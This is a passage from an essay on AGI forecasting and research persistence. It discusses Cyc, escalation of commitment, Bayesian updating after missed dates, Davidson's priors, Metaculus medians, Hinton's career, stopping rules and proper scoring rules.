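Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action, fits Cyc better. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's head of finance. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the others read that an earlier executive had chosen. All the students then saw the results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million on average, compared with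 about $9 million from those who had inherited the decision. Both groups had the same information about the company, so the extra $4 million came from feeling responsible for the original choice.

Lenat had far more responsibility for Cyc than any of Staw's students had for an imaginary company. He also knew far more about Cyc, and could have had good reasons to continue that an outsider would not see. The experiment suggests that a new director in 1995, reading the same progress report, would have been more likely to change course, but it cannot show that this would have been the right decision.

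Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza studied real projects in *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (2007). A Canadian programme rated inventions on 37 criteria for a small fee and told many of the inventors to stop. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman reports that this advice was very accurate. Of 411 inventions with the two lowest grades, only five reached the market and none succeeded. Yet 47% of the inventors who received such grades carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. Åstebro and colleagues found that inventors were more optimistic than the general population, and that those who were more optimistic or had already spent more were more likely to persist.

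Lenat never had an adviser with that kind of record, because nobody had evaluated hundreds of AGI projects and seen how they turned out. His critics were mostly researchers with rival approaches, many of which were also doing badly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Ignoring them was easier to justify than ignoring the Canadian programme, at least until machine learning began producing much better results than Cyc in the 2000s and 2010s.

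Liu suggests that Lenat's optimism may just be a selection effect, since only someone unusually optimistic would take on a forty-year project. Selection also affects which projects people write about. Lenat said in 2018 that Cycorp was the last large expert-system company still in business. The founders of the others had stopped or moved on, and few people tell their stories as examples of optimism. Cyc is an example of how a project can survive its missed dates, but we can't estimate from one example how often this happens.

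### The case for Cyc

Cyc's defenders mostly argue that Lenat had identified a real problem. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. Lenat provided this knowledge as logical statements from which a computer draws conclusions. Wolfram describes this as a classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

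Marcus defended Cyc as a serious attempt at something that other researchers were neglecting. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning was "mainly about perception", while everyday reasoning also involves a lot of inference. But he added that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy and that he did not know what would come of it. After Lenat's death, Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose own systems use material from Cyc, credited the project with the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture a significant part of common sense. He said that the field should learn from Cyc's successes and failures.

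Liu judges Cyc by what Lenat said it would become, and concludes that it has failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and may never reach it. Defenders can accept this and still think the knowledge base was worth building. Forbus's claim is harder to assess, because Cycorp published little about how much common sense Cyc contains. Wolfram's point about knowledge has held up, since today's language models contain an enormous amount of it. But they learned it from text, which Lenat had thought impossible without years of hand-coding first.

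The remaining argument for Cyc is that it might make language models more reliable. Cyc can list the assertions behind a conclusion so that a person can check them, while a language model may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer. In 1995, Lenat guessed that most applications would eventually combine Cyc with other methods, including neural networks. Mathematicians now do something similar when they run a language model's proof through a symbolic checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. Common sense is harder to check than mathematics because nearly all its rules have exceptions.

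Researchers could test whether Cyc helps a language model by giving the same model access to Cyc, to a search engine or to neither, and comparing its errors on everyday questions that Cycorp's staff had not seen. If Cyc reduced the errors more than the search engine did, forty years of entering knowledge by hand would have produced something that learning from text had not. Outsiders would need Cycorp's help to test the full system.

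## What a missed date should do to the next forecast

Analyses of past predictions have found that forecasters tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although Sarma and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a limited dataset. The pattern resembles the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2000 and again in 2020 may have learned nothing, but the two answers can also be consistent, depending on what the forecaster believed about the problem in 2000.

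### If the forecaster knows the rate

Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already (the hazard rate). The probability of twenty years without AGI is then 0.966 to the twentieth power, or about 50%, so her median is twenty years away. If twenty years pass without AGI, the chance in each coming year is still 3.4%, so her median is again twenty years away. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years that has already lasted twenty years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one.

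So "always twenty years away" can be a consistent forecast, but only if the forecaster has good reason to be sure of the rate, and a long wait should make them less sure. AI research began in 1956, about seventy years ago. If the median wait had been twenty years throughout, the chance of waiting this long would be about 9%, which is low but plausible. Shorter horizons become implausible much faster. If the true median wait for Musk's self-driving Teslas had been two years ever since his 2015 forecast, the chance of still waiting after eleven years would be about 2%.

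### If the rate is unknown

Nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI, so years without success are also evidence about how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is either fairly easy, with a 10% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and considers the two equally likely. Twenty years without success would happen 12% of the time if the problem were easy and 82% of the time if it were hard. After such a wait, the probability that it is easy falls from 50% to

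0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.82) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Her estimate of the chance of success in the following year falls from 5.5% to 2.2%.

A more realistic forecaster would allow for many possible rates. One simple version gives the probability that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years as

*b* ÷ (*b* + *t*)

where *b* is the median at the start. (This formula follows if the possible rates have an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*b*, so that low rates are more likely than high ones.) If *b* is 20, the probability of no AGI is 50% after 20 years. It halves again, to 25%, only after 60 years, because 20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 0.25. Someone who has waited 20 years without success should therefore have a remaining median of 40 years.

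| Years without AGI | Known rate: chance in the next year | Known rate: median wait | Unknown rate: chance in the next year | Unknown rate: median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 20 years | 4.8% | 20 years |
| 20 | 3.4% | 20 years | 2.4% | 40 years |
| 60 | 3.4% | 20 years | 1.2% | 80 years |

With an unknown rate of this kind, every year without AGI adds a year to the expected wait. A forecaster who starts with this model and says "twenty years" again after twenty years has made a mistake, unless she has learned something besides the fact that AGI hasn't arrived.

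### If the method may be wrong

Many forecasts depend on one method working, as Lenat's did. Suppose a researcher thinks her method has a 50% chance of being right. She gives it an 80% chance of producing AGI within twenty years if it is right, and none if it is wrong. By her estimates, out of 100 researchers in her position, 50 would have the right method and 40 of those would succeed within twenty years. Of the 60 who missed their date, only 10 would have the right method. If she misses her date, her confidence in the method should therefore fall from 50% to 10 in 60, or about 17%.

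If the right method has the same 80% chance in the next twenty years, her overall chance of succeeding in that time is about 13%, down from 40% at the start. After a second miss, her confidence in the method should fall to about 4%.

She could hide this fall without saying anything false. If the method is right and the chance of success is the same every year, the median remaining wait is always about nine years. She could tell interviewers for decades that AGI is nine years away "if this approach works", while the probability that it works drops towards zero.

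The drop depends on how likely she thought a correct method was to succeed by the date. If she had given it only a 20% chance within twenty years, a miss would lower her confidence in the method from 50% to 44%. People who make bolder forecasts should lower their confidence more after a miss. Her forecast for AGI in general need not fall as far as her confidence in her own method, since other routes remain.

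### When progress outweighs the wait

Passing time is only one kind of evidence, and often a weak one. The forecaster who thought the problem was either easy or hard had lowered her probability of "easy" to 13% after twenty years without AGI. Suppose a new system then does something that she considers ten times as likely if the problem is easy as if it is hard. This multiplies the odds of "easy" by ten and raises its probability to about 60%. Her estimate of the chance of AGI in the next year becomes 6.4%, which is higher than the 5.5% she started with twenty years earlier.

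A result is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely when AGI is near than when it is not. Cyc's million axioms were not such evidence, since people can write axioms whether or not a computer will ever learn from them.

The passage of time cannot explain how recent forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for HLMI in a large survey of AI researchers went from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, so the median wait shrank from 38 years to 24 in one year. On Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which cut the wait from about 50 years to about seven. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate at which AGI might arrive, had a median wait of 50 years in 2020, and learned only that AGI had not arrived by 2026 would have raised her estimate of the wait to 56 years.

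New evidence is the most natural explanation for such a large difference, since AI systems improved enormously in those years. But the people who answer a survey or use a forecasting site also change, so part of the difference may come from newcomers who already expected AGI sooner.

### Davidson's estimate from 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed attempt to work out how decades without AGI should change a forecast. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only a yearly report on the people and computing power in AI research, plus the news that AGI had not been built. By AGI he meant programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His figures describe what he thought in March 2021.

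Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events we know nothing about. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of success on the next attempt. If each year counts as an attempt, 64 years of failure give a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% for the period up to 2036.

But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is far too high for any ambitious project. The results also depend on the length of an attempt, which is an arbitrary choice. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance in the first ten years rises to 99%.

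Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, then in his preferred version the chance after *n* failed years is 1 in (*N* + *n*). This is a year-by-year form of the unknown-rate model above, with *b* equal to *N* − 1. A forecaster who begins at 1 in 100 reaches 1 in 200 after 100 failed years, and 1 in 400 after another 200.

Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year had fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. The failures changed the forecast little because someone whose initial median is 299 years isn't surprised when the first 64 pass without AGI. He concluded that a probability much below 5% for 2036 had to come mainly from an expectation, held before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

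That makes the starting chance the most important choice in the model and the hardest to defend. Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. His 11 examples had a median completion time of 75 years, but a list of completed advances leaves out searches that failed. He called all the arguments from these classes "fairly weak" and favoured a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

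Davidson also questioned whether to count years, since a year in which thousands of people work on AI with huge computers should count for more than a year in the 1950s. When he counted growth in total research instead, his central estimate for 2036 doubled to 8%, and when he counted growth in computing power, it reached 15%. Both were growing quickly, so he expected many more "attempts" in the next few years than in an average period of that length. He combined the three versions, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

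One objection is that research isn't a series of separate attempts, and nobody can sensibly say how likely the "first attempt" was to succeed. Davidson accepted that this picture was unrealistic, but argued that the attempts were only a way to produce a probability distribution over how much time or work AGI would take, and that a forecaster could judge the distribution directly.

The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which he acknowledged some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then were far from AGI. Since then, the same omission has become a reason to think them too low. Five more years without AGI would change the yearly chance in his central calendar version from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, whatever AI systems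 had learned to do by then. The version based on computing power would reflect the growth in computing power, but not AI systems' new ability to write software or prove theorems. His estimate is best used as a starting point, to which a forecaster then adds the evidence he left out.

### Revisions a forecaster can expect

Readers often take a changed date, such as a revision by the AI 2027 forecasters, as a sign that the first date was careless. This suspicion has some basis, because a coherent forecaster cannot expect her probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose she thinks an upcoming experiment is equally likely to raise her probability of AGI by 2040 to 80% or lower it to 40%. Her probability today must then be the average, 60%. If she says 50%, she already expects a higher number on average after the experiment, and she should say 60% now.

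The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040. It doesn't apply to the median date when we consider only futures where AGI has not yet arrived. Suppose the unknown-rate forecaster's median is 20 years. If the first year passes without AGI, her remaining median becomes 21 years, so her median date moves from year 20 to year 22. Her forecasts are coherent even though she knows in advance that each year without AGI will make her median date two years later.

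The probabilities show why. At the start she gives a 50% chance of AGI by year 20. After one year without it, this falls to 47.5%. But there was also a 1 in 21 chance that AGI would arrive during that year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is

20/21 × 47.5% + 1/21 × 100% = 50%

exactly where she began. The small chance of a large move towards "yes" balances the large chance of a small move towards "no". Until AGI arrives, though, everyone lives in a world where only the small moves have happened. Observers see her date slip year after year and never see the outcomes that would have balanced it. This is a selection effect, and it can make a careful forecaster look like a foolish one.

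Even when the probabilities themselves keep moving one way, a single run of such moves proves little. If five pieces of news are independent and each is equally likely to move a forecast up or down, all five will move it the same way one time in 16. With hundreds of people publishing forecasts, many will have such runs by luck. News can also share a cause. Someone who underestimated the value of larger computers would be surprised in the same direction by each larger model until she corrected the error.

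If an outsider could reliably predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision on many unrelated questions, that would be stronger evidence of incoherence, because the forecaster would be leaving out information she already had. Forecasters could make this easier to check by stating what they expect to say in a year if AGI has not arrived and nothing surprising has happened. The unknown-rate forecaster would write "two years later than now", and if she then moved her date by six years, she would need to explain why to readers.

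### The Metaculus median for weakly general AI

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" has been open since January 2020, long enough for forecasters to revise their median prediction in several ways. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the first three medians below in 2023, and the others come from Metaculus.

| Time of forecast | Median date | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 30 years |
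| About 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Between about 2022 and 2023, the median forecast moved almost 17 years earlier, which only new evidence or new forecasters could explain. January 2026 then passed with the question still open.

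From August 2025 to July 2026 the forecast date kept moving later, by 16 months in total, and the median wait grew from 20 months to 25. Over the whole period, the passage of time alone could account for this change. If the forecasters had learned only that no qualifying system had appeared, the date would have moved about 11 months later under a known rate and about 22 under the unknown-rate model. The revisions therefore don't necessarily show that optimists were postponing a failed prediction.

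The unknown-rate model does not explain every shift in the median forecast. In the two months to the end of October 2025, the median on Metaculus moved six months later, while the model would have moved it by about four months. Some forecasters may have seen disappointing news, or the group of forecasters may have changed.

The median then reversed direction, moving nearly a year earlier, to September 2027, in the three months to late October 2026. Anyone who had assumed in July that the date would keep slipping would have been wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during those months, which is an obvious possible reason, but we can't tell from a median why people changed their minds.

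A single median also doesn't show changes elsewhere in the forecast. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 50% chance of a qualifying system by April 2027 and a 75% chance by June 2030. By October 2026, the chance for April 2027 had fallen below 50%, but the 75% date had moved earlier, to November 2029. The group had become less confident that the system would arrive very early, but more confident that it would arrive this decade.

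The rule about predictable revisions applies to one person's beliefs, but this median combines the forecasts of about 1,800 people. The median could drift because pessimists had joined or optimists had stopped updating, even if each person's beliefs were coherent.

Some of the remaining wait may also have little to do with AI's abilities. The question requires one system to meet several criteria, such as answering the mathematics section of an American college entrance test from an image and exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the original rules on Metaculus, the question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it could pass. A capable system could exist for some time before anybody did either.

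If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the successful system was first described in public, not the day of the vote. January 2026 currently looks like a missed median date, but if the judges choose a system announced in 2025, that median will turn out to have been slightly too late.

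## When it is reasonable to keep going

The researcher whose confidence in her method fell from 50% to 17% after a missed date may still be right to keep working on it. Her confidence should depend on the evidence, but her decision to continue should also depend on how valuable success would be, how much time and money the work will take, and what else she could do.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He thought scientists should accept whichever approach had solved the most problems so far, but could reasonably pursue a newer one that was solving problems faster. In *Theory Pursuit*, Whitt gives the example of nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but were unwilling to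 accept it.

People can argue for years without disagreeing about much if they mistake reasons to work on a theory for reasons to believe it. The philosopher Cabrera thinks this has happened with string theory, an unconfirmed theory of fundamental physics. In his view, both the theory's critics and the defenders who want to change the rules of scientific method have made this mistake. Similarly, a good argument for funding an AGI project is not evidence that AGI will arrive by the project's date.

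### When a 5% chance is enough

Suppose that a ten-year project costs $50 million, has a 5% chance of success and would be worth $2 billion if it succeeded. Its expected value, after costs, is

0.05 × $2,000 million − $50 million = $50 million

so it deserves the money even though it will probably fail. Its director could honestly tell a funder both things. The project breaks even at a 2.5% chance.

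The 5% estimate may be too high, though, because people often choose projects whose chances they overrate, as Ann, Ben and Cleo did. If the true chance is 2.5%, the project only breaks even on average, and if it is 1%, the project loses $30 million on average. People will seldom discover the error from experience, because twenty such projects in a row would all fail 36% of the time even if each had a 5% chance, compared with 82% of the time if each had a 1% chance.

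A large enough prize makes almost any chance of success look sufficient. If AGI were worth $1 trillion, a $50 million project would need only a 0.005% chance of success to break even on average, and nobody can tell whether a project's chance is above or below that. The same prize applies to every AGI project, so its size doesn't help a funder choose among them.

A project that is worth its cost can still be the wrong choice. If the same people could spend the same money and years on something with a 10% chance of producing $1.5 billion, they would gain $100 million on average instead of $50 million. Success is also worth the full $2 billion only if nobody else would make the discovery. If a rival team would have made it two years later, the first team has only given the world two extra years of use.

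### Dividing the work among several approaches

If everyone in a field compares the options correctly, they may all choose the same approach, and the field as a whole may do worse. Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). For example, 100 researchers might choose between two methods that succeed or fail independently, where each extra person working on a method adds less than the one before.

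| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 48% | 12% | 54% |

The field gains by having 20 people work on the less promising method. Kitcher argued that ambition could produce such a split without anyone organising it. If everyone works on A, each person has a 0.5% chance of making the discovery. If 80 work on A and 20 on B, each person has a 0.6% chance on either method, ignoring the possibility that both succeed. A researcher who cares only about fame can therefore choose B even knowing that A is four times as likely to work.

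Under the priority rule, scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that this seemingly unfair rule spreads researchers across competing projects in roughly the way that benefits society, since a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

Both arguments assume that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed, and that each extra person eventually adds less. If method A needed 90 people to work at all, moving 20 of them to B would ruin it. That could happen in AI, where some methods work only with enormous computers.

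In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman dropped the assumption that researchers know each method's chance of success. He simulated researchers who each used whichever of two methods they currently thought better, shared the results with their contacts and revised their opinions. If the better method happened to give poor results early on, everyone could abandon it and, with no one testing it, never discover the mistake.

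Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large American study found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right about most ulcers.

In Zollman's simulations, the better method was more likely to survive if researchers shared results with fewer people, because a run of bad luck then didn't discourage everyone. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), which considers how a large group of astronomers should organise its work, notes that less connected groups reach the truth more often but more slowly. In the simulations, it also helped if researchers held stubbornly to their initial opinions, but when Zollman combined stubbornness with little communication, the groups stayed divided for too long and did worse.

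The benefit of limiting communication turned out to be less general than it first appeared. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of settings and found that less communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small experiments and two methods that were nearly equally good. AGI research has thousands of researchers, but their experiments give little evidence about which method will eventually succeed, so it isn't obvious whether limiting communication would help.

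These models also differ on whether a field needs people with false beliefs. In Zollman's model, researchers use only the method they think is better, so the unpopular method gets tested only if somebody overrates it. In Kitcher's model, 20 people work on B even if everybody knows that A is better. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018) simulated scientists with four research strategies and found that a mixed population did best overall. It compares the mixture to a diversified investment portfolio, and an investor can buy a risky share without believing that it will beat the others.

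The benefit therefore comes from varied effort. False beliefs can produce that variety, and perhaps often do, since people may work harder on ideas they believe in. But an overconfident researcher also gives overconfident forecasts. Other people can be glad that someone is trying an unlikely approach without accepting that person's date for AGI.

### Hirschman's case for underestimating difficulty

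The economist Albert Hirschman argued that some good projects begin only because their planners don't see the trouble ahead. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan that relied on local bamboo for about 85% of its raw material. A few years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had known all this beforehand.

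Hirschman explained this with two errors that cancel out. People underestimate their own ability to solve problems, so they attempt hard projects only if they also underestimate the difficulties. He called the second error the Hiding Hand. He recommended it only as a temporary aid for cautious people with little experience, and warned that they had to be "rather lucky" to end up with problems they could solve. His argument is therefore a poor defence of early AGI dates, because people who promise AGI within ten years don't usually lack confidence.

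*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If he was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually bring even larger unexpected benefits. In the 327 projects with figures for both, costs averaged 53% above forecast and benefits, measured by first-year use, averaged 11% below. Benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did in only 22% of these projects.

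Some projects did turn out as Hirschman described. A German light-rail line cost 78% more than planned but attracted 158% more use. But Hirschman studied only 11 projects and was drawn to stories with happy endings. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no sign that planners' estimates had improved over time, although Hirschman had expected experience to make the Hiding Hand less necessary.

Hirschman's defenders objected to the test. Philipp Lepenies argued in 2018 that statistics were the wrong way to understand an idea like his, and Lavagnon Ika called the test a straw man. Costs and first-year use do leave out some of what interested Hirschman. During long delays to an irrigation project in Peru, for example, officials turned it into a pilot scheme for giving land to landless farmers. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein answered part of this objection by noting that projects with disappointing first years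 tended to disappoint later too. In his reply, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg agreed that the Hiding Hand exists but denied that it is typical.

The test also doesn't show how many of the projects were worth building. With the average errors in the smaller sample, a project forecast to produce $3 of benefits for each dollar of cost would produce about $1.75, which is still a good return. One forecast to produce $1.50 would produce 87 cents. Overoptimistic planners would build both, but with accurate forecasts they would build only the first. Hirschman would answer that timid planners might reject even the first, but planners who overestimate benefits on average don't seem especially timid.

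### The researchers who kept working on neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton's career is probably the best argument for persistence in AI. He began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what simple neural networks could not do. His adviser, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up on neural networks. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton recalled promising to switch to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, if he couldn't make his networks work within six months, and then asking for another six months when the time ran out. He said he was lucky not to have told his adviser that it would take 50 years.

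Progress came in steps. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers, and in the 1990s banks used a network to read cheques. Two of Hinton's students slightly improved on existing speech recognition in 2009. In 2012 two other students helped him win an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the next-best team, and much of the field switched to neural networks.

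The forecasts that people made about neural networks and AI along the way were poor in both directions.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | US Navy, according to the *New York Times* | A neural network that can read and write in about a year | Missed by decades |
| 1970s | Hinton | Working networks in six months | Missed repeatedly |
| 2014 | Tomaso Poggio, MIT | At least 20 years of research before machines can describe images | Google announced a captioning system a month later |
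| 2015 | Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning | 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 10% chance of never | Not yet due |
| 2015 | Hinton | Human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" | In 2023 he changed this to 5 to 20 years |

The forecasts from 2014 and 2015 appear in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Poggio didn't concede, because he thought Google's system associated words with objects without understanding the pictures. By May 2023 Hinton was telling reporters he feared AI would become smarter than people (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*).

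Hinton's example supports persistence much better than early dates for AGI. In 2015 he had been working on neural networks for over forty years and still thought human-level AI was at least 55 years away. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research despite fearing that governments would misuse it, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A person with that motive doesn't need an optimistic forecast to keep going.

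Hinton's success also doesn't prove that his critics in the 1970s judged the evidence badly when they gave neural networks a low chance of success. He says it was plausible at the time to assume that computers would never become a million times faster. They did, and neural networks became far more useful with fast processors and large collections of data.

Citing only Hinton and a few others who succeeded leaves out everyone who persisted and failed. Lenat and Goertzel also persisted for decades. Suppose that 200 researchers stick with unpopular approaches for 30 years and 10 of them succeed. All 200 will have ignored decades of criticism, but publishers will mostly want memoirs from the 10 who succeeded. A student choosing a career needs to know that only 5% of the persistent researchers succeeded, and she can't learn that from the memoirs.

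Allen Newell, another founder of AI, allowed for the possibility that he was wrong without changing his forecast. In the 1980s he was at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the AI research was symbolic. According to Hinton, Newell did not believe in neural networks but thought it good to have one person there working on them, and Hinton became that person.

### Rules for stopping

Nobody enforced Hinton's six-month deadlines. Stopping rules matter more for expensive projects, and funding one student is cheap. Enforcing the deadlines would have saved very little money and might have driven an important researcher out of the field.

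Suppose the funder of the $50 million project first pays $10 million for a test. A method that would eventually succeed has a 90% chance of passing, and one that would eventually fail has a 20% chance. The funder pays the other $40 million only if the method passes.

| True chance of success | Average gain if the funder pays everything at once | Average gain if the funder pays in stages |
|---|---|---|
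| 5% | $50 million | $71 million |
| 1% | −$30 million | About zero |

Paying in stages helps even when the director's 5% is accurate, because the funder usually avoids the second payment. If the true chance is 1%, paying in stages removes nearly all of the expected loss. However, one good method in ten fails the test and loses its funding.

These figures depend on a test that distinguishes good methods from bad ones. If both kinds passed 90% of the time, the funder would learn nothing. Cyc's million axioms were a poor milestone for this reason, and learning to read by 1995 would have been a much better one. The funder also has to set the test beforehand, since a team that chooses its milestone afterwards can pick something it has already done.

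Outside judges help because people who chose a project tend to put more money into it after bad results, as Staw found in an experiment with business students. But outsiders have biases too. Longuet-Higgins understood Hinton's work and still thought it was the wrong approach, so a panel of researchers like him would probably have ended it.

Hirschman also thought that projects whose problems appear early may need backers with a long-term commitment. He compared a scheme to grow groundnuts in East Africa with a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls in Uganda. The two began at about the same time and soon ran into similar financial trouble. Officials abandoned the groundnuts after a few years. The power station had lean years but survived, and its managers eventually found new customers in Kenya and smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival didn't prove that building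 it had been a good decision.

From 1971 to 1976, ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded an AI programme on speech understanding with a clear test and deadline. A study group set the goals before the work began. Within five years, a system had to understand continuous speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of cases. The group also limited how much computing the system could use.

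*Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes how Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon built several systems it expected to throw away. The first, in 1972, got an average of 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. The second, in 1974, got 51% wrong. The third, Harpy, combined the best features of both. In September 1976 it met the programme's goals with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a 5% rate of errors in meaning, and it ran about ten times faster than required. Reddy called the programme one of the few in AI to fulfil a five-year prediction on time and within budget.

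He was hardly a neutral judge, because he had also belonged to the study group that set the goals. But the group had stated the goals as numbers, so other people could see which systems fell short. Dennis Klatt, another member of the group, reviewed the programme in 1977 and reported that Harpy understood 95% of test sentences, while the other three systems understood 74%, 44% and 24%.

The goals were also narrower than they sound. Harpy recognised only requests about documents, phrased in a fixed grammar, so it was far from understanding ordinary conversation. ARPA did not fund the follow-up programme that researchers wanted, and returned to speech on a large scale only in the 1980s. The statistical approach of Reddy's second system then became standard in speech recognition. In 2009, Hinton's students began to replace parts of it with neural networks.

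## How to score a forecast whose event has not happened

ARPA could grade its five-year speech-understanding programme once the time was up and the researchers had run the test, but nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI by 2040 that way. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040 probably also gave it some chance by 2025, though, and anyone can check that part now. Statisticians call such a case censored because they have seen only part of the wait.

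Before scoring a forecast, the grader has to write down what the forecaster meant by AGI, since a system could meet Mollick's standard and fail Hassabis's. She then turns the forecast into probabilities by date and records any conditions and whether they held. If the forecaster said only "AGI in 2030", the grader should ask for a probability or leave the forecast unscored, because 2030 could be a median, a most likely year or a target. Finally, she scores the probability the forecaster gave to what has happened so far.

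### Two scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores below 0.

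| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The Brier and log scoring rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, having given it 1% instead of 10% raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth but doubles the log penalty. A forecaster who gave the event 0% gets an infinitely bad log score, however well they did on other questions.

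Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Take a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, her expected Brier score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and if she says 100% it is 0.30, which is worse. A rule that used the plain gap between *p* and *o*, without squaring it, would reward exaggeration, because she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that some studies of long-range forecasts had not used a proper rule.

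### Scoring the years that have passed

In 2010, say, one forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2020, and another gave it 10%. AGI did not arrive. The first had given that outcome 50% and the second had given it 90%, so the result favours the second by

0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

A reader who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should now put 64% on the second and 36% on the first, a modest change after a decade. If AGI had arrived, the result would have favoured the first forecaster by a factor of 5, because the first had given it a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1.

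The Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which makes the second forecaster look 25 times better. The log scores are −0.69 and −0.11. Their difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.8, so it directly measures how strongly the evidence favors the second forecaster.

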